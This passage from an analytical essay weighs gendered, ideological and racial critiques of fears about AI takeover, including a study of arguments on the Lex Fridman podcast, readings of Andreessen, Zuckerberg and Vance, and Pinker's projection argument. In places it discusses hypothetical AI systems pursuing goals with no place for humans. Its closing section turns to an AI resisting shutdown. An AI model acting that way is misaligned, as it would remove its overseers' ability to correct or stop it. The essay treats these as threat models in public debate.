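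Across the five articles, Horváthová found alarming language, machines described as if they were people, and a tendency to treat technical progress as unstoppable. The journalists said little about how AI could cause extinction. They typically quoted a famous person's warning, then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China. This is a fair criticism of the journalism, and readers can check most of it against the articles.

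Despite the dissertation's title, only about one paragraph of the analysis concerns gender. Horváthová observes there that the five articles cite only male sources from the global north, and that one of the few women they mention appears because someone had misused her picture. Drawing on Wajcman, she adds that technology is an important source of men's power today, and concludes that the debate needs a "gendered lens". In her background chapter, she also notes that scholars have seen science fiction as a mostly male domain. She traces the fear of machine takeover partly to *Frankenstein*, but does not discuss why a male myth draws so much on a novel by a woman. One explanation comes from Easlea, who read the novel as a warning about male scientists.

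These articles cite no women as sources, but that is little evidence about fear of AI in particular. The Guardian's writer also cited only men, in an article that rejected the warnings. The same few people, including Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, appear repeatedly, so the five articles are not independent evidence of whom journalists consult. Reporters may have cited just as few women in stories about smartphones. To find out, a researcher could count the men and women quoted in all 196 articles and in a sample of other technology news from the same newspapers.

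Horváthová acknowledges that the five articles she analysed cannot represent the debate. They make up less than 3% of the relevant articles, and she chose them for variety, so they can't show how common any feature is. She also discloses that her politics are left-wing, that she opposes discourse about distant and abstract outcomes of AI, and that she began the project because she had noticed how much newspapers wrote about the apocalypse. Readers can therefore allow for her views, but a second analyst with different politics would have been a better safeguard.

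A more serious problem is that her theory makes it hard for any article to count against her conclusion. She relies on the idea that both promoters and critics help to build myths about technology. The Daily Mail's alarm therefore counts as myth-making, and so does the Guardian's scepticism, because its writer ended by calling AI an "alien" that even engineers don't fully understand. But the writer may be right about this, because engineers have a limited understanding of what happens inside large neural networks. Many safety researchers study these networks for that reason.

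### Crary on longtermism

Other critics read whole bodies of philosophy as ideology. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Alice Crary, examines the work of Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers who founded effective altruism and later defended longtermism in popular books.

The calculation she objects to supposes that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-hundredth of a percentage point would then save, on average, 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 million lives. Few projects that help people alive today could match that. The argument assumes that an extra person with a good life makes the world better. Many people think instead that how well people live matters, not how many of them there are, a view that philosophers call the intuition of neutrality.

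Crary thinks the dispute over neutrality is empty, because it assumes that someone can measure well-being from a detached standpoint outside any particular society. In her view, people who adopt this standpoint cannot properly understand the injustices that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements fight, because understanding them requires knowing the history of the institutions that cause them. Longtermists therefore tend to leave the existing economic system alone, which she thinks helps explain their success with rich donors.

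Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could end humanity, and MacAskill's "best guess" was that some people would survive even 15 degrees of it. Crary argues that ranking dangers this way makes huge numbers of deaths seem relatively unimportant. She adds that those who die are mostly from racialised and Indigenous groups, and says there is a racist strain in longtermist thought.

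She also wonders why longtermists rank AI above the environment, given that Ord accepts that environmental damage could cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely. She suggests one reason may be that runaway AI looks to them like a problem they can address with the tools they already have. This explanation would support a version of the agenda claim, but it has nothing to do with masculinity.

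Crary says her objections are "not at base about" the fact that a group of white men at an elite university created longtermism. A feminist could take her argument further. Feminist philosophers have often described the ideal of a detached, impartial observer as masculine, and some of the women who spoke to TIME said effective altruists used this ideal to dismiss their feelings. But Crary's essay does not develop that argument, so it is poor support for the claim that the field's culture is masculine.

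Crary's treatment of MacAskill also shows how selective quotation can affect such readings. She writes in the main text that neither he nor Ord really acknowledges the need for substantial social change to protect the environment, but she reports in an endnote that MacAskill says he favours "systemic change" and wants companies like Shell to go out of business. She calls this empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities. She may be right, but someone who read only the main text would not know that he says he favours such change.

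Longtermism is also less important to the fear of AI than her essay implies. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades doesn't need to count future generations to think this matters, since more than eight billion people are already alive. Refuting the arithmetic about trillions of people wouldn't address that worry. It would have more effect on someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but still a priority because of the size of the future.

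### Eugenics and "white crisis"

Gebru and Torres make a broader argument in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, where they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have related hopes, such as spreading intelligence through space or creating a machine far more intelligent than any person.

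According to Gebru and Torres, these movements inherited ideas from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideas now motivate the effort to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. As Horváthová summarises their case, even AI companies' idea of safety goes back to the eugenicists' visions of utopia and apocalypse, and much of the money comes from billionaires who support one or more of the movements.

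Gender plays a small part in this argument. Gebru and Torres include sexism, along with racism, xenophobia, classism and ableism, among the attitudes they think passed from the eugenicists to the people building AI. Someone could develop this connection further, since eugenic programmes tried to control women's reproduction. But sexism among a movement's predecessors doesn't explain why its members fear machines. Linking it to the projection claim would require a separate argument that people who want to rank human beings also expect a machine to rank itself above them. Cave makes such an argument, based on the long history of using intelligence to justify rule.

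Defenders of these movements often reply that this is guilt by association. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth-control clinic in 1921, was a committed eugenicist, but few people think this is a reason to oppose contraception. Even if some transhumanist ideas came from eugenicists, a person can hold them today for different reasons.

This reply is weaker when living members of the movements have expressed similar views. Crary cites an anti-Black email that Nick Bostrom wrote in the 1990s. He apologised for it in 2023, in a post that she also considers racist. She also cites a 2013 doctoral thesis in which the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries were more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives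 in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he never withdrew the reasoning. These examples are evidence about particular people's views on race and class.

Another common objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. The bundle includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community who wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired effective altruism, has criticised longtermists for their focus on extinction. Torres has said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not belong in the bundle, but other writers are sometimes less careful. Horváthová, for instance, describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist, although he has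 publicly criticised the movement. She also credits Bostrom with founding the Future of Life Institute, when he actually founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

The label can still be useful, because opponents may share assumptions that outsiders find strange. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that machines could match or exceed human minds and that AI will largely determine the future. But a shared ideology cannot explain why Yudkowsky fears AI and Andreessen doesn't. That difference must come from something else, such as their beliefs about how the technology works.

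Syed Mustafa Ali, a scholar of computing and race, offers another explanation of the fear of AI. In a 2019 article, he connects talk of existential risk from AI to "white crisis", the anxiety that arises when people who are not white challenge white dominance. He thinks this talk may also help keep that dominance in place, though perhaps only as rhetoric. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci had argued that popular books about AI retell Jewish and Christian stories of apocalypse and salvation, an account that Ali argues neglects race.

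Ali's account is close to the projection claim, with white people in the place of men. Gender plays little part in it. Its evidence has the same weakness as Easlea's birth metaphors, since two kinds of writing about decline and catastrophe may resemble each other without one explaining the other. The account would be more convincing if studies found that people who feel threatened by the loss of white dominance also fear AI more, after accounting for their other beliefs.

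### Essays on the companies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives. He wrote that senior people sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. Rebecca Solnit, a writer well known for her feminist essays, responded that month in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026). She reported that some people suspected a publicity stunt, and took this suspicion as a sign of how deeply the public distrusts the industry.

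She also reported that friends who work on climate change saw no need to wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because data centres were already burning enormous amounts of fossil fuel. Her examples of harm do not depend on whether men are responsible for it. One is a site in Texas that Amazon had acquired, where 35 gas turbines could generate 7.65 gigawatts. Others include a false intelligence report, prepared with AI, that reportedly almost led the United States into a war with China, and a lawsuit accusing a health insurer of using a faulty model to deny care to elderly patients.

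Solnit shows that someone can distrust the people who warn about AI without thinking the danger is imaginary. In her title, she accuses the companies of wanting to kill people, and her examples describe damage she thinks they are already doing. Her complaint is about recklessness and greed, which is compatible with Coxon's warning.

Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* says more about gender. It applies the composition claim to executives, describing effective altruism as popular among "a narrow group of men (and it is mostly men)" at the top of large technology companies. The essay also suggests that these men are building a god in the hope that nobody will ever tell them "no" again. A wish for unlimited power might well motivate someone to build AI, but it would not explain why other people fear it. Wallens, who calls the worldview behind extinction warnings patriarchal, is one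 of the few critics in this group to apply an argument about gender to the warnings themselves.

### Arguments from 493 podcast episodes

Close readers choose their own examples, so it is hard to know how typical those are. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), who study organisations and decision-making, tried a more systematic method in *Why They Disagree*. They collected the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, except for two that were unavailable. The episodes run from 2018 to March 2026 and are interviews with scientists, technologists and other public figures, often two or three hours long.

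Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and broke the guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They also added premises that a guest had assumed but not stated.

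The researchers then compared each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones. This made 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after leaving out those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 82% of these pairs as real contradictions. For nearly all of the contradictory pairs, the models also identified the premises that clashed and the "root" disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other disagreement.

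Yann LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine permanently. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they had three root disagreements. They disagreed about whether progress would be gradual enough for developers to add safeguards, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage was permanent, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance.

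Koçak and colleagues did the same for arguments about jobs and human relationships, such as friendships with chatbots. The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each type.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
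| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes or forecasts. About 11% are about values, although values make up nearly 17% of the premises in these arguments. So the guests mostly disagreed about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people can control them. This fits poorly with the idea that ideology is the main divide between people who fear AI and people who don't, at least in the reasons they give.

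People often leave their values unstated, so the method could have missed some of this conflict. Koçak and colleagues answer that the models looked for unstated premises, and values were the type they most often filled in. They also cite a separate project in which forecasters and AI experts with opposing views spent months discussing their differences. That project also found that the main disagreements were about causes and forecasts.

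The researchers also catalogued 70 causal arguments across the two sides. Only one speaker attributed fear of AI to male status anxiety, arguing that prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around them, that a more intelligent machine would threaten their identity, and that this affects what they say about existential risk. Cave's suggestion is similar. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and eight that the real risk is people misusing AI. Five said that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. Two argued, like Horváthová, that a century of robot fiction has taught people to be afraid.

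Only one other argument in the catalogue is specifically about men, and it comes from the pessimistic side. One speaker worried that sexual devices with AI would make men unnecessary, and saw this as a step towards technology taking over mankind. This fear of men losing their place fits the projection claim, but only one speaker expressed it.

The catalogue is better evidence of whether pessimists imagine machines that want to rule. The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers made, was that a very capable AI might pursue goals that have no place for human beings. This argument doesn't require the machine to hate people or enjoy commanding them. Four speakers described a hostile uprising like the one in the *Terminator* films.

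These counts depend on whom Fridman invites. Scholars of gender are more likely to publish their criticisms in journals and essays than to make them on a technology podcast, so the status argument may be more common elsewhere. The researchers also revised their instructions to the models many times using these interviews, and might need to revise them again for another set. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later step of comparing arguments.

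For every neutral conclusion about AI, women on the podcast gave about 44% fewer pessimistic ones than men did, after adjusting for profession and the date of the episode. This figure combines all the topics in the study, from education to surveillance, so it does not show that women worried less than men about extinction.

Koçak and colleagues say that they study the reasons people express, and that they make no claim about why people give those reasons or whether their private thinking is the same. This is the most important limit for the projection claim. A man who fears losing his status to a machine could still talk entirely about software bugs and the speed of progress, so no analysis of transcripts, however large, can rule out that fear. Researchers would need separate evidence about the speakers, such as a measure of how much they care about rank, to find out whether the men who care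 most about it are also the most afraid.

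## The same reading applied to those who dismiss the risk

If masculinity explains why some people fear AI, it should be weaker among people who dismiss the danger. Men lead both groups, so counting the men in each won't show whether this is true. But critics have looked for masculinity in the warnings about AI, and the same reading can be applied to what accelerationists, company leaders and opponents of regulation say.

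In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called people who predicted an AI doomsday irresponsible, and Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Six years later the two men talked publicly about fighting each other in a cage, and a rumour placed the match in the Colosseum. A gender scholar writing in Fortune (2023) called such fights "performances of virility" and said they tend to coincide with a belief that masculinity is under attack.

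That reading treats Musk and Zuckerberg alike. Kielos-Marçal had explained Musk's fear of AI by his urge to conquer, but Zuckerberg was just as keen on combat and far less worried about machines. Musk is still an awkward example for either camp. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, points out that Musk warns about AI surpassing human intelligence while failing to put guardrails on his own AI.

### Andreessen's manifesto

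The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen compares societies to sharks, calls human beings "the apex predator" and lists aggression among the values he admires. "We are not victims, we are conquerors," he writes. "Existential risk" is the first name he lists for what he considers a demoralisation campaign "against technology and against life". He also lists "tech ethics", so he is attacking AI ethics as well as AI safety.

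Gender scholars do not seem to have published a close reading of the manifesto, but Easlea's method is easy to apply to it. Andreessen describes technology as "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" and says those forces must "bow before man". He says he is paraphrasing an older manifesto, which is the Futurist manifesto of 1909 by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom he lists among the "patron saints" of his movement. Marinetti was writing about poetry, which Andreessen replaced with technology. Andreessen left out a passage a few lines later in which Marinetti glorified war and contempt for women and promised to fight feminism.

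A critic looking for a masculine wish for mastery would find strong evidence in Andreessen's writing. He also writes that technology doesn't care about anyone's gender, which is some evidence against that reading. But the people he names as saints are mostly men. Fast Company's *Tech bro podcasts are obsessed with alpha men* counted 50 men and six women among them.

The Fast Company article, by a journalist, places Andreessen in a wider cult of "Great Men" among technology podcasters. One of its examples is Lex Fridman, whose guests Koçak and colleagues later analysed. Women made up less than 12% of his first 400 or so guests. People who fear AI and people who don't have both been making their cases on this mostly male podcast.

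Published criticism of the manifesto has mostly concerned subjects other than gender. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* presents it as a continuation of nineteenth-century empire, justified by the idea that superior societies win an evolutionary struggle. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by AI executives on how one-sidedly they promoted technology. It rated both of Andreessen's texts as extreme, but found a 2022 text by another investor, Hemant Taneja, remarkably balanced. Andreessen's language therefore does not represent everyone who wants to build AI quickly.

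Like some of the critics of AI safety, Andreessen explains his opponents' beliefs by their psychology. He thinks they suffer from "ressentiment", a term Nietzsche used for the bitterness of the weak towards the strong, but he gives no evidence for this.

### Zuckerberg's "masculine energy"

In January 2025 Zuckerberg, whose company was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that many companies had become "culturally neutered". Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Most Companies Need More ‘Masculine Energy’* (2025) reports that he wanted a culture that "celebrates the aggression a bit more". He also said that companies want feminine energy too, and that society already has plenty of masculine energy. Hinchliffe and Ajemian replied in *Mark Zuckerberg says corporate America needs more ‘masculine energy’* (2025) that men run 89% of Fortune 500 companies.

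Gender scholars have said more about this remark than about any of the others. Many commentators accused Zuckerberg of toxic masculinity, but Morgan (2025), in *Why does Mark Zuckerberg want more ‘masculine energy’ in the corporate world?*, thought the remark reflected patriarchy, a system that normalizes men's power over women and benefits all men, even those with little power themselves. Morgan observed that a company with a $62 billion profit had hardly been neutered, and suggested that the story appeals to men who feel their position is under threat. Bridges and Anthony, in *On the Crisis of (White) Masculinity*, find that people have told such stories for the past two centuries, repeatedly announcing a crisis of masculinity.

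The feminist writer Soraya Chemaly took a view close to Morgan's in HuffPost's *Please Don't Be Like Mark Zuckerberg. Jobs Don't Need 'Masculine Energy.'*, saying that Zuckerberg was restoring a power structure he had always wanted. Aschenbrenner, in *Fragile Toxic Masculine Energy*, objected instead that even Zuckerberg's critics accepted that masculine energy exists and merely asked for a better balance with the feminine kind. She traced the idea to modern spiritual beliefs about life forces, mixed with popular beliefs about testosterone. She also saw the same competitiveness in universities, where academics prove themselves by winning arguments and hiding weakness.

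Morgan and Aschenbrenner don't discuss AI, and Zuckerberg was talking about offices. His remark is still unusually direct evidence about a culture, because he heads a company and openly called the conduct he wanted to honour "masculine". Critics of AI safety usually have to infer what a culture honours from anecdotes.

### Vance and the race with China

In February 2025 the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told world leaders in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator's *Read*). Gender scholars seem not to have written about this speech. The phrase "hand-wringing" is weak evidence that Vance was mocking anxious women, because English speakers also use it for dithering men.

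Vance has been more explicit when speaking about men. Later that month he complained to a conservative conference that American culture wanted to make people androgynous. Some replies in AlterNet's *'You capitulated to Russia'* accepted his standard and said he fell short of it. One novelist contrasted "true masculine strength" with being "a jerk without accountability". Ms. Magazine's *JD Vance Picks Up Where Charlie Kirk Left Off* (2026) analyses a different speech and describes the right's side of the culture war as a "full-throated defense of traditional masculinity". These examples make a gendered reading of the Paris speech more plausible, though it would still be a guess about what he meant.

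Vance's talk of winning also reflects a belief that the United States is in a race with China. The Trump administration's allies called their July 2025 summit "Winning the AI Race" (Fortune, 2025). This language fits the idea of a dominance culture well because it presents AI as a contest over which country will command the other.

But people who fear AI helped start the talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under President Biden grew concerned about artificial general intelligence after ChatGPT appeared. They came to believe that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, mainly by restricting China's supply of chips. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent voice on catastrophic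 risk, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Critics of the race talk have paid more attention to old Western fears of being overrun by China than to masculinity.

Opponents of regulation also have fears about AI. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) studied how Fox News has discussed the risks of AI since ChatGPT's release. The channel presented them mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by the left, and as something for individuals to handle themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism. This explanation concerns capitalism and its enemies rather than gender, so it neither supports nor undermines a reading based on masculinity. It does make it harder to divide people into those who fear AI and those who don't.

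### Whether opponents call caution feminine

Cohn's physicist "felt like a woman" after he reminded his colleagues that they were discussing 30 million deaths. If opponents of AI safety also treat caution as feminine, that would be evidence of a masculine culture on their side. They often call caution weak but seldom call it feminine outright.

The clearest example from 2025 is a picture Marc Andreessen posted in response to Pope Leo. That November, the Pope asked people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Andreessen reposted the message with a screenshot of a female journalist looking sceptical as she interviewed the actress Sydney Sweeney. *The Pope Offers Wisdom*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the image was deliberately unflattering and meant to contrast the journalist with a confident and attractive Sweeney. Andreessen later deleted his post, according to Gizmodo's *Marc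 Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025). He had answered a man's appeal to conscience with a picture of a disapproving woman. He didn't say why, so the gendered reading is an inference, though a natural one.

In February 2026 Musk criticised Anthropic for letting Amanda Askell shape the character of its chatbot, Claude, work she has compared to raising a child. According to The Blaze, he wrote, "Those without children lack a stake in the future." People sometimes say this about childless men, but women hear it more often, and here it served to question a woman's authority over how an AI system should behave. Musk also warns about AI, so he is not a clear example of someone who dismisses the danger.

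Officials have more often contrasted toughness with education. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that his department was building weapons, "not chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* (2026) quotes the speech and argues that Claude is one of the most politically neutral models. Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (2026) reports that in February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms or lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Experts cited in NPR's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026) thought officials were using "woke AI" to mean any safety protection. Hegseth's contrast between warriors and professors makes caution look soft and privileged. A feminist might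 add that it makes caution look unmanly, although he did not mention women.

Other remarks are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* attacks a researcher who made dire predictions when he resigned from Anthropic. "Hysteria" comes from the Greek word for the womb, and doctors once diagnosed it mainly in women. But the researcher was a man, and few people who use the word today think of its origin.

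In March 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that AI would weaken educated voters, who mostly support the Democrats, and give more economic power to working-class voters, who are "often male". Futurism's *Woe Is Men* quotes him describing those who would lose power as "often female", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected his remark to the advantage women had gained in jobs requiring a degree. Karp was predicting that AI would shift power between the sexes, and he did not say in this remark whether to be careful with it.

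These are all memorable remarks by famous men. To find out how common the pattern is, a researcher would need to sample ordinary arguments against AI safety, count how many use gendered insults, and compare that share with the share in arguments about another subject, such as tax policy.

### What a shared trait can explain

A trait that is equally common on both sides of a dispute cannot by itself explain why the sides differ. If 80 of 100 prominent people who fear AI admired mastery over others, and so did 80 of 100 who dismiss the danger, knowing that a person admired mastery would not help predict their side, because half the admirers would be on each side. If only 40 of those who dismiss the danger admired mastery, two-thirds of the admirers (80 of 120) would be people who fear AI, and the trait would help predict a person's side.

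Nobody has measured whether masculine bravado is more common among people who warn of the danger or people who dismiss it, but the manifesto and the call for masculine energy make it hard to believe that it is rarer among those who dismiss it. The sociologist David Bloor's principle that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause would also require them to study people on both sides.

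In 1964 the historian Richard Hofstadter identified a "paranoid style" on the American right. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) found the same style in AI coverage at both Fox News and the New York Times, so an outlet's politics could not account for it.

A shared trait can still matter in combination with something else, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but is also present in houses that don't burn. It's Her Factory's *We're Through Being Cool* (2025) suggests how masculinity might work this way. It discusses the masculinity of technology entrepreneurs and right-wing influencers, who avoid anything that seems feminine. Many people now regard writing and drawing as women's work, partly because the work pays badly. According to the essay, a man who prompts an AI system to write or draw can enjoy the results while acting as master of a subordinate.

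On this account the wish for mastery makes men like AI, whereas Kielos-Marçal thinks the wish makes them fear it. Both could be right, since a man who wants to be master would welcome a machine he expects to control and dread one he doesn't. Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", which safety researchers doubt. Both sides could have the same wish but disagree about whether people can control the technology. Masculinity might still explain why both sides so readily discuss AI in terms of masters and servants, but that would support the claim about culture more than the claim that fear of takeover is projection.

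### Different masculinities on each side

The best reply draws on Connell's point that there is more than one masculinity. e-flux's *Femmunist Intimations* summarises Connell's 1995 book *Masculinities*, which sorts them into four broad kinds. Connell also described a tension between masculinity based on direct command, as in armies and boardrooms, and masculinity based on technical expertise. In 2003, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young added the protector, a good man who guards his household against dangerous men outside it and expects the people inside to obey him in return.

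A critic can use these types to explain why the sides differ. Andreessen would be a conqueror, who thinks fear is shameful. A safety researcher might be a protector, who needs a threat to guard people against, or an expert, who gains standing from a problem that only technical people can solve. Seaborn describes a similar type, "geek masculinity", in which men earn respect by mastering technology. Distinguishing these types is better than treating all masculinity as a wish to dominate, and it would explain why people in AI safety rarely sound like Andreessen.

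However, the types fit almost anyone. Andreessen writes like a conqueror, but he also says that slowing AI down would cost lives and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder", which is a protector's argument. He also praises technical education and "radical competence", as an expert would. Amodei warns the public about AI, runs a technical company and wants military superiority. A critic who already knows what a man thinks about AI can therefore always find a masculinity to match, and there are many to choose from, since the papers in Seaborn's review drew on about 30 theories and frameworks.

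Message testing shows how easily the reply can be made to fit new results. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. This counts against the idea that conservative men reject caution as unmanly. But the successful message began with present problems, including harm to children, so a defender of the theory could say that it appealed to the men as protectors, and could have explained a failure by calling them conquerors.

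To rule out this kind of fitting after the fact, researchers would have to assign the types before they knew anyone's views. They could define the protector, the expert and the conqueror, then give coders interviews in which each person talks about family, work or sport but never about AI. If two coders working separately often disagreed about a person's type, the types would be too vague to explain anything. If the coders agreed, the researchers could check whether the protectors feared AI more than the conquerors did. They should include women, because Connell's masculinities are patterns of conduct that women can also adopt, and a theory that worked only for men could not explain why some women warn about AI.

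The theory can also be tested on people who change their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, became publicly alarmed in 2023. Both said that the abilities of new language models had made them expect dangerous AI much sooner. To support the theory, researchers would need evidence that the two men had first moved from one masculinity to another. They could look for the same sequence in other converts, and in people who have stopped worrying. They would also need to compare protectors and conquerors who expect similar progress in AI. If the two groups were equally afraid, the types would describe how each side talks but not explain why anyone joined it.

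## The argument that takeover fears project male dominance onto machines

Some critics think people who fear an AI takeover are wrong about the machines because they are projecting, which in psychology means attributing one's own traits to someone else without realising it. These critics could be right even if men on both sides of the AI debate share a masculine style.

### Versions of the claim

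The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of this argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He asked why an intelligent machine would want to disable its safeguards. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it does not supply the goal. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". In his view, people who imagine robots deposing their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many of them never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocent people or rule over everyone else.

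In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, added examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They suggested that if humans had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead.

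In a 2016 article quoted by Boing Boing, Kate Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". Her remark is often grouped with the arguments about projection, but someone at the top of a hierarchy can fear a rival without imagining that the rival shares his desires. Crawford was describing who had the most to lose, as Cave later did.

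The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attributed takeover fears to capitalism instead of maleness. In a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, quoted in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system designed to pick strawberries. The system keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described a company that pursues growth regardless of the consequences. According to Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017), he wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He later said that most fears about technology are really about how capitalism will use it, according to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

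Shah (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *Silicon Valley's Birth Canal Obsession*, writing that Silicon Valley thinks being smarter "entitles you to dominate others". She cites Bill Gates, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, all of whom have said that the width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains, whereas computers have no such limit. It is odd that so many people mention this, and Shah has good reason to dislike hearing women's bodies described as a bottleneck. But the remarks she quotes are about how intelligent machines might become, not about whether intelligence gives anyone a right to rule. The institute also wants governments to stop companies from building such machines.

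### The steps in the argument

Pinker's argument, with the help of Zador and LeCun, has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection gave some animals, including many men, a drive to dominate others.
2. Intelligence helps an animal or a machine to reach its goals but does not produce this drive.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they will lack the drive unless someone builds it in.
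4. People who fear a takeover assume that intelligent machines will have the drive anyway.
5. Those people must have got the assumption from their own psychology.

The argument's account of animals is selective. Female spotted hyenas outrank the males in their clans, and dominant female meerkats often kill other females' pups. But the argument requires only that some intelligent animals lack the drive to dominate, and orangutans may well be an example.

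The fourth step misrepresents what the main writers on AI risk believe. In 2008, seven years before Pinker's essay, Yudkowsky warned against attributing human motives to machines. He argued that an AI system could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. Some people imagine a robot uprising, but few of the pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast did.

Even if everyone who feared AI imagined a tyrant, the fifth step would not follow, because they could have learned to expect one from films or from the history of empires. Pinker himself later offered an explanation of this kind, which concerns the history of ideas and doesn't depend on testosterone. In his 2019 chapter *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he traced the fear partly to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of all creatures from lowest to highest.

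Pinker was also calm because he thought AI was progressing slowly. In 2015 he called its progress "hype-defyingly slow" and joked that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. He therefore expected engineers to have plenty of time to correct mistakes. In 2019 he added that AI succeeded only at tasks that required no abstract or step-by-step reasoning. This is no longer true. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they complete long programming projects by themselves. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton estimated that AI would surpass people within 5 to 20 years (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, CNN). Pinker's confidence that safeguards would keep up depended on slow progress, though his point about alpha males doesn't.

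### Resisting shutdown without wanting power

The standard reply starts by accepting Pinker's point that intelligence and goals are separate. Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the goal of curing malaria or of making as many paper clips as possible.

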